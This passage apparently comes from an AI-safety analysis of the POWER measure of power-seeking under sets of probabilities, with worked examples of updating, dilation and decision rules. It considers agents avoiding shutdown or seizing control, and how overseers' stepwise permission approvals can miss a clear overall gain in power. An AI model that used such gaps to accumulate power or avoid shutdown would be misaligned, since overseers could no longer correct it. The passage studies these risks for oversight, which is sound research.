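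The axioms are also much less compelling when an observer does the ranking, because the observer is not placing a bet and gains nothing from hedging. In the economic models, the set of distributions comes from the chooser's own rankings of menus, but an observer of an AI agent has to build that set from other evidence.

Some people prefer fewer options. Dekel and colleagues mention people who want to avoid temptation or to commit themselves for strategic reasons, and *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) models people who may want a smaller menu because others will judge their choice in hindsight. POWER can't represent such preferences, because an extra option never lowers it. This is another reason not to read the score as a prediction of what the agent will choose, though it isn't a flaw in a measure of ability.

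Most economic models of flexibility have only two stages, the choice of a menu and the choice from it. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* (Krishna and Sadowski) extends the theory to choices over many periods, using recursive equations like those for Markov decision processes. But its decision-maker is uncertain about future tastes for immediate consumption, while POWER draws one reward function that applies at every step.

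Measures of freedom are closer to POWER than models of menu choice are, because they are often meant to judge other people's situations. They also raise a similar problem about which preferences to include. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, describes Bob, who prefers being a doctor to being a farmer but comes to prefer farming after a new government bans medical education. If we judge his freedom by the best job available according to his current preferences, he seems to have lost nothing. Judged the same way, an AI agent trained to want only shutdown has the highest possible POWER in OFF.

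Some economists respond by using the preferences that a person could reasonably have, but Costella notes that people disagree about what is reasonable and that outsiders have trouble discovering someone's deeper values. Costella instead uses the person's actual preferences to judge whether an option helps them express themselves, which depends partly on having alternatives they can reject. That gives a reason to value options a person will never choose, but it relies on self-expression being important to people, so applying it to an AI agent would need a new argument.

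## Learning about an agent's goals and judging sequences of actions

The comparisons so far used a fixed credal set and a single choice. In practice, an observer learns about an agent over time, and the agent takes many actions in a row. Sets of priors behave differently from a single prior in both cases. (The calculations below that name no source are worked out here.)

### Dropping priors and updating them

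Some evidence helps the observer decide which priors to keep. Suppose the observer starts with a prior for every θ from 0 to 1, where θ is again the probability that only one of three outcomes is good. The observer then learns from training records that at least half of such agents find two outcomes good. The observer drops every prior with θ above 1/2 and leaves the others unchanged.

When the set shrinks like this, every unanimous ranking still holds and new ones may appear. VETO leads BOOST by 0.2 − 0.3θ, which was negative for some of the original priors but is at least 0.05 for those that remain. Troffaes notes that shrinking the credal set also shrinks the set of optimal options under interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility. Gamma-maximin lacks this property, and here it switches from BOOST to VETO. An observer who announced gamma-maximin's first ranking has to withdraw it,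 which doesn't happen under unanimity because the pair was unranked until the set shrank.

Watching the agent gives evidence about its goal, which changes the probabilities inside each prior. The usual method is the *generalized Bayes rule*. As Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, define it, one applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set separately and then takes the smallest and largest results. If an agent with goal R would show the observed behavior e with probability L(R), each prior p becomes

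p(R | e) = p(R) · L(R) / Σ p(R′) · L(R′),

where the sum runs over all goals R′. Every prior has to give e a positive probability, or the division fails. Updating a mixture of priors gives a mixture of the updated priors, with different weights, so the observer only has to update the extreme points.

Suppose θ lies between 0.25 and 0.6, so VETO has more POWER than BOOST under every prior. The observer sees the agent choose BOOST over VETO in a test, and believes such agents pick the better action for their goal 90% of the time. An agent with one good outcome is nine times as likely to make that choice as an agent with two, so the observation multiplies the odds θ/(1−θ) by nine. θ then lies between 0.75 and 0.93, so BOOST has more POWER under every prior. A unanimous ranking can therefore reverse when the observer updates the priors, though not when the observer only drops some of them. This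 seems right, since an observer with a single prior in the original range would also reverse the ranking on the same evidence.

But if θ can be anything from 0 to 1, the observer learns nothing from the same test. Multiplying the odds by nine leaves θ = 0 and θ = 1 unchanged, and the values between them still fill the whole range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this problem belief inertia. Walley accepted it as a consequence of starting from complete ignorance, and pointed out that nearly vacuous sets of priors can still lead to reasonable conclusions. Susanna Rinard instead concludes that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief.

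Walley's point holds for VETO and BOOST. If θ starts between 0.01 and 0.99 and the agent's errors are independent from test to test, three choices of BOOST in a row raise the lower end to 0.88, above the 2/3 at which BOOST overtakes VETO. But the number of tests needed to pass 2/3 depends on the starting range, and with a lower end of 0.0001 it would take five.

### When learning widens the interval

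Suppose a developer tossed a fair coin to decide whether to train an agent on goal A or goal B. State A is a terminal state with reward 1 under goal A and 0 under goal B, so its POWER is 1/2. A colleague who knows the result will tell an observer only how it relates to some other claim, such as that an old log entry is genuine. The observer knows that this claim is independent of the coin toss but has no idea how probable it is.

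The colleague reports that the goal is A exactly when the entry is genuine. Let c be the probability that it is genuine. Before the report, "goal A and genuine" had probability c/2 and "goal B and not genuine" had probability (1−c)/2. The report leaves only these two cases, so the probability of goal A is now

(c/2) / (c/2 + (1−c)/2) = c.

Since c can be anything from 0 to 1, the POWER of state A widens from exactly 1/2 to the interval [0,1]. If the colleague had reported the opposite, that the goal is A exactly when the entry is *not* genuine, the probability would be 1−c and the interval would again be [0,1]. Widening that happens whichever way the evidence turns out is called *dilation*.

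The philosopher Roger White considers dilation a sign that something is wrong with imprecise probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he appeals to the principle that your present opinion should match the opinion you expect to have later. The observer knows that the interval will be [0,1] after either report, so by this principle it should be [0,1] already. The encyclopedia's answer is that each prior in the set satisfies the principle, since the average of c and 1−c is 1/2. The two reports also lead to different sets of priors. A prior that gives goal A a high probability after one report gives goal B a high probability after the other, but the interval doesn't show this.

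Pedersen and Wheeler argue in *Demystifying Dilation* that the best-known examples of dilation seem paradoxical because people treat the evidence as irrelevant when it is relevant under some of the priors. Dilation can't occur if the hypothesis and the evidence are independent under every prior. Here the goal and the log entry are independent, but the goal and the *report* are independent only if c = 1/2. The set includes a prior that gives probability 1 to the entry being genuine, and an observer with that prior would learn the agent's goal from the report.

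Other responses change the method of updating. Henry Kyburg always selected the most precise estimate available, which avoids dilation but conflicts with Bayes' rule. Dempster's rule, an alternative for a special class of credal sets, divides the largest probability of "goal A and the report" by the largest probability of the report. If the observer allows any dependence between the goal and the log entry, these are 1/2 and 1, so the rule gives goal A a probability of 1/2. It gives goal B the same probability, so the POWER of state A stays at exactly 1/2. The generalized Bayes rule still gives [0,1]. Gong and Meng attribute such conflicts to a relationship that the model leaves unspecified, and argue that choosing a rule takes judgment because each rule makes its own assumptions about that relationship. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) likewise holds that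 no single operation should be called "the" update. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, consider both changing the rule and excluding the credal sets that dilate.

Abandoning sets of probabilities might not remove the problem either. Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* shows that a much broader class of theories also allows rational people to become less opinionated as they gather evidence.

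In the log-entry example, the wide interval seems to represent the observer's knowledge fairly, because the entry does tie the agent's goal to something the observer is ignorant about. But dilation can also come from a dependence that nobody meant to include in the set of priors.

The contamination sets, which combine a trusted prior with a share ε of any other prior, have this fault. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions*, give a formula from Walley for updating them. It amounts to replacing ε with

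ε′ = ε / ((1−ε) · p₀(e) + ε),

where p₀(e) is the probability of the evidence under the trusted prior. Take the independent uniform prior with ε = 0.1, which gave OFF the interval [0.45, 0.55] and ON the interval [0.60, 0.70]. Now the observer learns which of the two places in the left-hand room the agent prefers. Under the uniform prior, each answer has probability 1/2 and says nothing about OFF or ON. But ε′ is 0.1/0.55 = 2/11, so the intervals widen to [0.41, 0.59] and [0.55, 0.73], whichever place the agent prefers. Since 2/11 is more than 1/7, the unanimous ranking of ON above OFF disappears too.

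This happens because the "any other prior" includes one on which agents that want to be off also prefer the first place, and another on which they prefer the second. Whichever place the agent turns out to prefer, the observation supports one of these priors. Each further fact of this kind, with probability 1/2 under the trusted prior, doubles the odds of doubt ε/(1−ε) again, so an observer who collects enough irrelevant facts about an agent can no longer say anything about its power.

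Most observers would not accept that. They can prevent it by requiring the alternative priors to treat the two places in the left-hand room alike and to make the preference between them independent of the rewards in OFF and ON. Requiring symmetric alternatives also protects the ranking, because the new fact doesn't involve OFF or ON's places. The updated priors still treat those states alike, so the guaranteed lead of ON over OFF stays at 0.15.

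### Two bets that guarantee a gain

The best-known objection to sets of probabilities in sequences of choices comes from Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*. Someone offers you two bets, one right after the other, on whether it will rain tomorrow:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

You know in advance that both offers are coming, you care only about money, and you will learn nothing about the weather in between. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5. If your probability of rain is a single number, you take bet A when it is below 60% and bet B when it is above 40%, so you always take at least one. But if your probability ranges from 10% to 80%, each bet has a positive expected value on some priors and a negative one on others, so a permissive rule such as E-admissibility or maximality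 lets you refuse bet A and then bet B. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would end up with nothing when they could have been certain of $5.

Elga considers several ways to rule out refusing both bets. One is to bet according to the midpoint of your range, here 45%. You would then value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45, and if you accept such an exact price, you have little reason to object to an exact probability. Another is to say that refusing bet A narrows your range to 60–80%, so that you want bet B. But refusing a bet is no more evidence of rain than putting on a raincoat is.

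You could also keep your beliefs unchanged and treat refusing bet A as a commitment to take bet B, or call the sequence of refusals irrational without calling either refusal irrational. Elga argues against both responses with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Taking or refusing bet B has the same monetary consequences for her whether she has refused bet A or was never offered it, so Elga concludes that the same choices about bet B must be rational in both cases.

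Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. They defend rules that permit refusing both bets without requiring it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also argue that if this kind of argument worked, it would prove that no two goods are ever incommensurable, which seems too strong. Levi accepted that someone may refuse both bets, because he saw no obligation to use the same distribution for both decisions. Pedersen and Wheeler say that Elga confuses a sequence of choices with a single choice among plans. The two are interchangeable with one prior but not with a set of priors. Someone choosing among all four combinations at once would never refuse both bets under maximality or E-admissibility, since taking both is better by $5 under every prior.

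### Gamma-maximin and unwelcome information

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) later conceded that the argument fails against one rule, Gamma-maximin. A person who follows this rule and looks ahead sees that they would take bet B after taking bet A, to secure the $5, but would refuse B after refusing A, because B's worst expected payoff is negative. So they take both bets. But Elga also notes, crediting Seidenfeld, that Gamma-maximin sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. With a single prior this can't happen under ordinary assumptions, because I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information is worth having in expectation.

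In the log entry's example for power, a designer wants the agent to have as much POWER as possible and must place it permanently either in state A or in a terminal state called FLAT, which has reward 0.4 under both goals. Without the colleague's report, state A has POWER 1/2 and FLAT has 0.4, so every rule picks state A. After either report, the lower POWER of state A is 0, so Gamma-maximin picks FLAT. A designer who foresees this would give up as much as 0.1 of the agent's POWER to avoid hearing the report.

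The designer could instead choose a plan in advance, with an instruction for each report. The plan "state A after either report" is worth 0.5 under every prior, while "FLAT after either report" is worth 0.4. Lower POWER is 0.2 for the two plans that use FLAT after only one report. A designer who applies Gamma-maximin to plans therefore chooses state A after either report, but a designer who applies it after receiving the report chooses FLAT.

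Huntley and Troffaes study when two methods of choosing a plan agree. The first applies the decision rule to all the plans together. The second, *backward induction*, starts from the last decisions, discards whatever the rule rejects, and works back to the beginning with the plans that remain. They prove that the two methods give the same plans for maximality and E-admissibility if every prior gives every possibility a positive probability. For Gamma-maximin, backward induction may keep only a plan that is inferior to one it discarded, as it does with FLAT.

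Interval dominance also fails, but for a different reason. In Huntley and Troffaes's example, one option has the interval [2, 3] and another is worth exactly 1, so the first dominates. If each option is instead available only when a fair coin lands heads, and tails gives the same uncertain payoff in both cases, the intervals become [1.5, 3] and [1, 2]. These overlap, so the first option no longer dominates. The shared payoff widens both intervals, even though it cancels when the options are compared under each prior.

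Maximality and E-admissibility do better here, but their guarantee holds only for a designer who commits to a plan in advance. Both rules reject the plan "FLAT after either report". Once a report has arrived, though, both permit FLAT, because state A may now be worth less than 0.4. A designer who waits for the report before deciding can therefore end up carrying out the rejected plan, as in Elga's double refusal.

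### What carries over to an observer

Much of this matters less when the observer only classifies actions. An observer who leaves two pairs unranked has not turned down any money, and nobody can exploit a refusal to rank. Dilation only makes the observer's result less informative.

The problem with Gamma-maximin does carry over. An observer who uses it ranks state A above FLAT today, knowing that any report tomorrow will reverse the ranking, so there seems to be little reason to trust today's ranking. The unanimous ordering can lose a ranking in this way, but it can't reverse one on every possible report. Under each prior, today's difference between two actions is the average of the differences after each report, so if today's difference is positive, the later ones can't all be negative.

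Elga's example also raises a problem for the observer about how to combine verdicts on successive changes. Suppose an AI system's permissions correspond to BOOST, and an overseer is asked to approve a change to VETO and, a month later, a change from VETO to SURGE, which raises the probability of one outcome, chosen by the agent, to 4/5. The system can't change its own permissions; if it could, the POWER of BOOST would already include what SURGE makes possible. The table gives the change in POWER at each step.

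| Change in permissions | Two outcomes good | One outcome good | Unanimous ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOOST to VETO | +0.2 | −0.1 | unranked |
| VETO to SURGE | −0.1 | +0.3 | unranked |
| BOOST to SURGE | +0.1 | +0.2 | clear gain |

If θ can be anything from 0 to 1, the priors disagree about each step, but the two steps together raise the system's POWER by at least 0.1 under every prior. Reversing the sequence, from SURGE to VETO to BOOST, gives a clear loss, even though the priors still disagree about each step. The general rule, which Huntley and Troffaes list among the standard properties, is that the lower value of a sum is at least the sum of the lower values and may be higher. In the forward sequence, each step has a lower value of −0.1, but the whole has a lower value of +0.1, because the prior that is worst for one step is good for the other. If every step raises POWER under every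 prior, however, the whole sequence must too.

An overseer who blocks only clear increases in power would therefore approve both requests, even though together they produce a clear increase. Comparing each request with the original permissions as well as the current ones would reveal this at the second request. Elga's objection about Sally doesn't apply to this remedy, because the overseer can treat the change from VETO to SURGE as unranked whatever the history and still judge the two changes together to be a clear increase. But the overseer must decide which permissions count as the original ones, and resetting that baseline after every approval would bring the problem back.

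Under gamma-maximin, the changes at each step always add up to the change over the whole sequence, because they are differences in a single score. By lower POWER, the first change is a loss of 0.1 and the second a gain of 0.3, for a total gain of 0.2. However, the sign of the first change depends on the baseline. If power is measured as the gain over a uniform lottery, VETO has a higher worst case than BOOST, so the first change counts as an increase. The total is positive under both measures, as it must be when all the priors agree that power increases overall.

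A step can also rank above an alternative even when its plan achieves nothing extra. Under every prior, an agent that enters the fork on its way to OFF has at least as much POWER there as it would have by going directly to OFF. This is because POWER is calculated from the best continuation for each possible goal, including continuations the agent won't follow. An observer who knows that the agent will shut itself down at the next step should judge the plan by where it ends.

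## What it takes to say that an action seeks power

Decision theorists built the rules of the earlier sections for someone who has to act. As Troffaes sets up the problem, a person must pick one decision from a set of available ones and wants the one that performs best. An overseer of an AI system has a different job, which is to look at an action and decide whether to call it power-seeking. A rule can be good at choosing and bad at labeling. (The calculations below that name no source are worked out here.)

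### Why a shortlist is not a label

An overseer can turn a choice rule into a label by calling an action power-seeking if the rule keeps it. Suppose the credal set includes a prior under which the agent is certain to value all states equally. All actions have the same POWER under that prior, so they tie for first place, and no action outranks another in the unanimous ordering. Maximality and E-admissibility then keep every action in every environment, so the overseer labels them all. A stricter overseer could label only an action that outranks all the others, but with this credal set no action would get the label in any environment.

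Even with indifferent agents ruled out, none of the actions VETO, BOOST, SPLIT and RANK outranks another if the probability θ that only one of the three outcomes is good can be anything from 0 to 1. Maximality keeps all four actions, and E-admissibility keeps all but SPLIT.

A shortlist is also never empty. If an agent can only choose between two kinds of permanent shutdown with equal POWER, both rules keep both options, and the overseer would have to call both power-seeking. An action can also drop off the list without becoming weaker. With only VETO and BOOST available, both rules keep BOOST. If the agent gains access to SURGE, which raises one outcome of its choice to probability 4/5, both rules drop BOOST, because SURGE has more POWER under every prior. BOOST still gives the agent what it gave before, so it should not lose the label just because a stronger action is available.

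Bradley treats a choice rule only as a reason to reject the options it removes. In Bradley's comparison, a vegetarian who crosses out every dish with meat has not decided that the remaining dishes are equally good. This reading doesn't help an overseer, who needs a statement about one action that holds whatever other actions are available.

### A verdict from one difference

Since Turner and colleagues define power-seeking only by comparison with another action, an overseer can fix a reference action r and compare each action a with it. The lower difference is the minimum of E_p[g_a − g_r] over the credal set, and the upper difference is the maximum. There are three possible verdicts:

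- a seeks more power than r if the lower difference is positive,
- a seeks less power than r if the upper difference is negative,
- the comparison is undetermined otherwise.

This is the unanimous ordering, applied in both directions to one pair, so adding other actions to the list cannot affect it.

Whether an action seeks power depends on the reference. Suppose the agent is at the fork, where it can wait, step into OFF, or step into either of ON's two places. Waiting keeps four places within reach, so its POWER under the independent uniform prior is 4/5, compared with 2/3 for entering ON and 1/2 for entering OFF. The table gives the lower and upper differences when the observer mixes that prior with a 10% share of any other prior.

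| Action | Compared with accepting shutdown | Compared with waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown (enter OFF) | – | less: −0.37 to −0.27 |
| Enter ON | more: 0.05 to 0.25 | less: −0.22 to −0.12 |
| Wait | more: 0.27 to 0.37 | – |

Entering ON seeks more power than accepting shutdown and less power than doing nothing. An overseer's report that an action "seeks power" is therefore incomplete unless it names the action used for comparison.

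An idle agent often keeps all its options, so if doing nothing is the reference, as seems natural, hardly any irreversible action then counts as power-seeking. The result of waiting also depends on other people. Suppose the agent's overseers toss a coin, once, to decide whether to switch it off while it waits. Under the uniform prior, waiting is then worth 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 4/5 = 0.65, slightly less than entering ON. The possible shutdown changes the verdict under that prior, even though the agent's action is the same as before.

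Accepting shutdown has the opposite fault, since almost any way of carrying on counts as power-seeking by comparison. A robot that works for another ten seconds before switching off would count, as would one that disables its off switch. Tarsney argues that a destroyed agent has no further effect on the world, and that a surviving agent could, with some idealization, produce the same result by doing nothing. Surviving therefore offers everything that destruction does, and gives at least as much power under every prior, symmetric or not. The argument fails for the shutdown prior in the OFF and ON example only because the agent there can care about being off, which an agent in ON cannot imitate.

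For an audit, a better reference may be the least powerful action that still gets the task done. "More power" would then mean that the system took more power than its task required, which is closer to what worries people. But someone has to list the possible actions and decide which ones get the task done. If the least powerful of these differs from one prior to another, the overseer has to choose the reference on other grounds.

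### How large a difference should count

A positive lower difference can be tiny. For example, ON's lower difference over OFF is 0.02 when 90% of the weight may go to any symmetric prior. The overseer can require a minimum difference m, so that an action counts as seeking more power only if its lower difference exceeds m, and less only if its upper difference is below −m. With m = 0.05, the comparison between ON and OFF becomes undetermined.

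A minimum also allows a fourth verdict, that the difference is between −m and m under every prior. Without this verdict, an action that does exactly what the reference does would count as "undetermined", even though the difference is zero under every prior.

The overseer could use the discount rate to set m = 1−γ. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a move that the agent can reverse in one step changes its POWER by at most 1−γ, so the overseer would never label such a move. For γ = 0.99, this means ignoring differences of up to 0.01. This value of m makes sense only if the scale of rewards is fixed. An agent could also still gain a lot through many small steps, so the overseer should also compare the agent's current position with its starting position.

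### Alarms that need one prior or all of them

An overseer who has to act on the verdict must decide how to treat undetermined cases. They can raise an alarm whenever the difference is positive under at least one prior (a positive upper difference), or only when it is positive under all of them (a positive lower difference).

Suppose 300 developers each ask to change a system's permissions from BOOST to VETO. Each developer's training process has a fixed rate θ at which it produces agents with one good outcome, and the 300 rates are evenly spaced between 0 and 1. The change raises POWER when θ is below 2/3, so 200 of the requests would increase POWER. The overseer does not know the rates exactly, and the credal set for each request contains every rate consistent with the evidence.

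| What the overseer knows about each rate | False alarms, one prior enough | Misses, all priors needed | Undetermined requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| The rate to within 0.1 | 30 | 30 | 60 |

As long as each set contains the correct rate, the one-prior alarm never misses an increase and the all-priors alarm never sounds falsely. Exactly one of them is wrong in every undetermined case, so their errors add up to the number in the last column. Switching alarms replaces one kind of error with the other, while better evidence reduces both.

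Most people would rather put up with false alarms than miss a dangerous system, which favors the one-prior alarm. But its false alarms can be absurd. If the set is built by mixing the uniform prior with any other prior, and the other prior's share is above 1/7, the alarm sounds even when an agent chooses OFF over ON, because the other prior can be one under which the agent wants only to be off. A cautious overseer who uses this alarm must therefore be strict about which goals the set allows. The all-priors alarm is better for an overseer who must convince the developer, because the developer can't reject the verdict by preferring a different prior from the set.

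### Four tests

The rules from the earlier sections can also be used to compare an action with a reference action. Four conditions seem reasonable for this comparison. For maximality and E-admissibility, one action "ranks above" another when the rule keeps the first and drops the second.

- *Added options.* If one action leaves the agent with every option that another does, and perhaps more, it never ranks below the other.
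- *Staying on.* ON ranks above OFF when every prior in the set gives half its weight to the independent uniform prior and half to some symmetric prior.
- *Baseline.* Measuring the payoffs from a different zero for each goal never changes a ranking.
- *Irrelevant action.* Adding an action to the list never reverses the order of two others.

| Rule | Added options | Staying on | Baseline | Irrelevant action |
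|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| Unanimous ordering | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Maximality | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| E-admissibility | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Gamma-maximin | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Gamma-maximax | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Hurwicz score | passes | passes | fails | passes |
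| Minimax regret | passes | passes | passes | fails |

Every rule passes the test of added options because extra options never lower the agent's payoff, whatever its goal. Interval dominance fails to rank ON above OFF because their intervals overlap. If the set instead contained every symmetric prior, without the half share for the uniform prior, OFF and ON would tie under some of them, and only minimax regret would still put ON strictly first.

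The drawback of the three rules that pass every test is that they leave pairs such as VETO and BOOST unranked. Tarsney's Proposition 5 implies that an observer who allows every symmetric prior can't avoid this.

### Adding an irrelevant action

Bradley illustrates the last condition with a diner who orders chicken from a menu of fish, steak and chicken. The waiter comes back to say there is no more fish, and the diner switches to steak. This seems odd because the diner was not going to have the fish anyway.

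Minimax regret switched the order of VETO and BOOST in the same way when SURGE was added. SURGE ranked first, but adding an action that ranks last can also cause a switch. BID, for example, is an attempt to seize control that succeeds with probability 3/4 and then lets the agent bring about any outcome. If it fails, the agent gets its worst outcome. BID is worth 0.75 no matter how many outcomes are good.

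| Action | POWER, two good | POWER, one good | Regret without BID | Regret with BID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VETO | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| BOOST | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| BID | 0.75 | 0.75 | – | 0.25 |

If only one outcome is good, BID is now the best action, and VETO falls 0.25 short of it. If two are good, VETO is still the best, and BOOST falls 0.2 short. BOOST therefore moves into first place, and BID ties with VETO for last. An overseer who used this rule would call VETO more power-seeking than BOOST, then reverse that ranking once the agent also had BID, a poor chance to seize control.

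None of the other rules can do this. Interval dominance, the unanimous ordering, Gamma-maximin, Gamma-maximax and the Hurwicz score compare two actions using only their own payoffs and the credal set, so adding a third action cannot change the comparison. Under maximality and E-admissibility, an action that survives among a set of options also survives among any smaller set that includes it. So if b survives and a does not, adding more actions cannot make a survive.

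Adding an action to the list can still separate two actions that were level, as VETO does with SPLIT and BOOST under E-admissibility. This is acceptable in a rule for choosing actions, but not in one for labelling them as power-seeking. Judging each action against a fixed reference avoids this problem, provided that the overseer does not define the reference by the list. If the reference were "the weakest action available", adding a weaker action could cause every other action to be labelled power-seeking.

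### When more POWER is a detour

An action that seeks more POWER isn't necessarily one that agents will usually take, as the detour described by Turner and colleagues showed. We can reproduce and explain their numbers with a small addition to the running example. Suppose a very patient agent can go straight to ON or first enter HALL, where it can stay or move on to ON. From HALL it can end up in any of three places, so HALL has POWER 3/4 under the independent uniform prior, compared with 2/3 for ON.

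The third of agents that like HALL best go there and stay, and they gain 1/4 on average from having the extra place. The other two thirds prefer one of ON's places. They could also reach it through HALL, but that takes an extra step, so they go straight to ON. The average advantage of HALL is 1/3 · 1/4 = 1/12, all of it from the minority that like HALL best. The median advantage is zero, or slightly less if the extra step is counted. Turner and colleagues say that POWER depends on the mean of optimal value, while the probability that an action is optimal behaves more like a median.

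A credal set does not remove this gap. If the set contains all symmetric priors under which ties have probability zero, HALL has more POWER than ON under every prior in the set, but exactly a third of agents go to HALL under each one. The observer therefore needs to assess the agent's choice separately, using the lower and upper probability that the agent prefers one action to the other.

| Comparison | POWER | Chance that the agent picks the first |
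|---|---|---|
| ON and OFF | higher under every prior | 2/3 |
| HALL and ON | higher under every prior | 1/3 |
| Going down and going up, in Tarsney's example | higher under every prior | 1/2 |
| VETO and BOOST | higher under some priors only | anywhere from 0 to 1 |

Only the first row supports a prediction that agents will tend to choose the more powerful position. Turner and colleagues describe such cases as forks, where two actions lead to separate sets of final situations and one set contains a copy of the other. At such a fork, the action with the larger set tends both to give more POWER and to be optimal when the agent cares about long-run average reward. HALL is not a fork of this kind because both routes lead to ON.

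They think forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. In Pac-Man, for instance, a player next to a ghost might die by going left but could reach thousands of final situations by going another way. Most reward functions then favor not going left, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

### Having power and pursuing it

Philosophers have raised a broader version of the same objection. Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate when discussing instrumental convergence. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the claim that they would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with many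 goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

Gallow draws a similar distinction between what would be valuable to have and what it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, since the attempt would take time he would rather spend on other things and would probably fail. Judgments about POWER concern what would be valuable to have. They compare how well agents could do after an action and leave out what agents give up to get there. In HALL, agents give up only a single step, but that is enough to deter two thirds of them.

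Gallow also doubts that random desires favor survival or resources in particular. Under his assumptions of independence and symmetry about a shared mean, an agent is as likely to prefer any one complete plan to another as the reverse. Actions that leave more choices for later are favored because more plans begin with them, but this need not be a bias toward staying alive. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of the same work, describes an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Only one plan starts with the safe option, so an agent that commits to a plan in advance is much more likely to play the first round.

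A commenter on the draft described an environment in which early steps such as improving one's technology give an agent more control later, and argued that most random goals would favor taking them. Gallow answered that more plans begin with such steps, but that these plans also leave more to chance, which counts against them, and he did not know which effect would be larger. The commenter then objected to comparing plans in pairs, because any two plans can be equally attractive on average even if nearly all the best plans begin with the same step. For example, when OFF is compared with just one of ON's two places, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, but its favorite of all three is in ON two times out of three. The commenter also proposed making the environment deterministic and keeping the number of actions fixed, so that neither of Gallow's two effects would apply.

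*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines the prior question of what it means for something to "promote" a goal, and considers accounts based on probability and on fit. POWER measures help with a goal by the expected value that the agent can reach, and this assumes one answer to that question.

In defense of the power-seeking argument, Tarsney points out that some gains in power are worth a sacrifice whatever the agent's goal. Suppose the lotteries available in one position all lie in the interior of the set available in another. Then every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes does strictly better in the second position, and would accept some risk of a bad outcome to get there, though the risk might have to be very small. An agent might also have scruples about power, but Tarsney suggests that someone who knows nothing about its goals has no more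 reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it. Such preferences would make behavior harder to predict, but agents could still lean toward power on balance. Even a weak prediction would matter, since in his view a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be worrying enough.

The second reply works only if people are that ignorant. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, so they describe what might happen if designers used no judgment. A set of symmetric priors has the same limitation, but a credal set doesn't have to be symmetric. A defender can build it from what is known about a system's training and check whether the verdict still holds. It may not. For example, evidence that the designers quite possibly gave the system a wish to be off would leave ON and OFF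 unranked. A verdict that did hold would be harder to dismiss than one based on a count of permuted goals.

Even then, it would not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Thorstad observes that an agent that wants to benefit humanity or save the whales also does better with more power in this sense. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when POWER-seeking disempowers others. To show that an action with a positive lower difference endangers people, the defender would also have to measure how the action affects those people's power.
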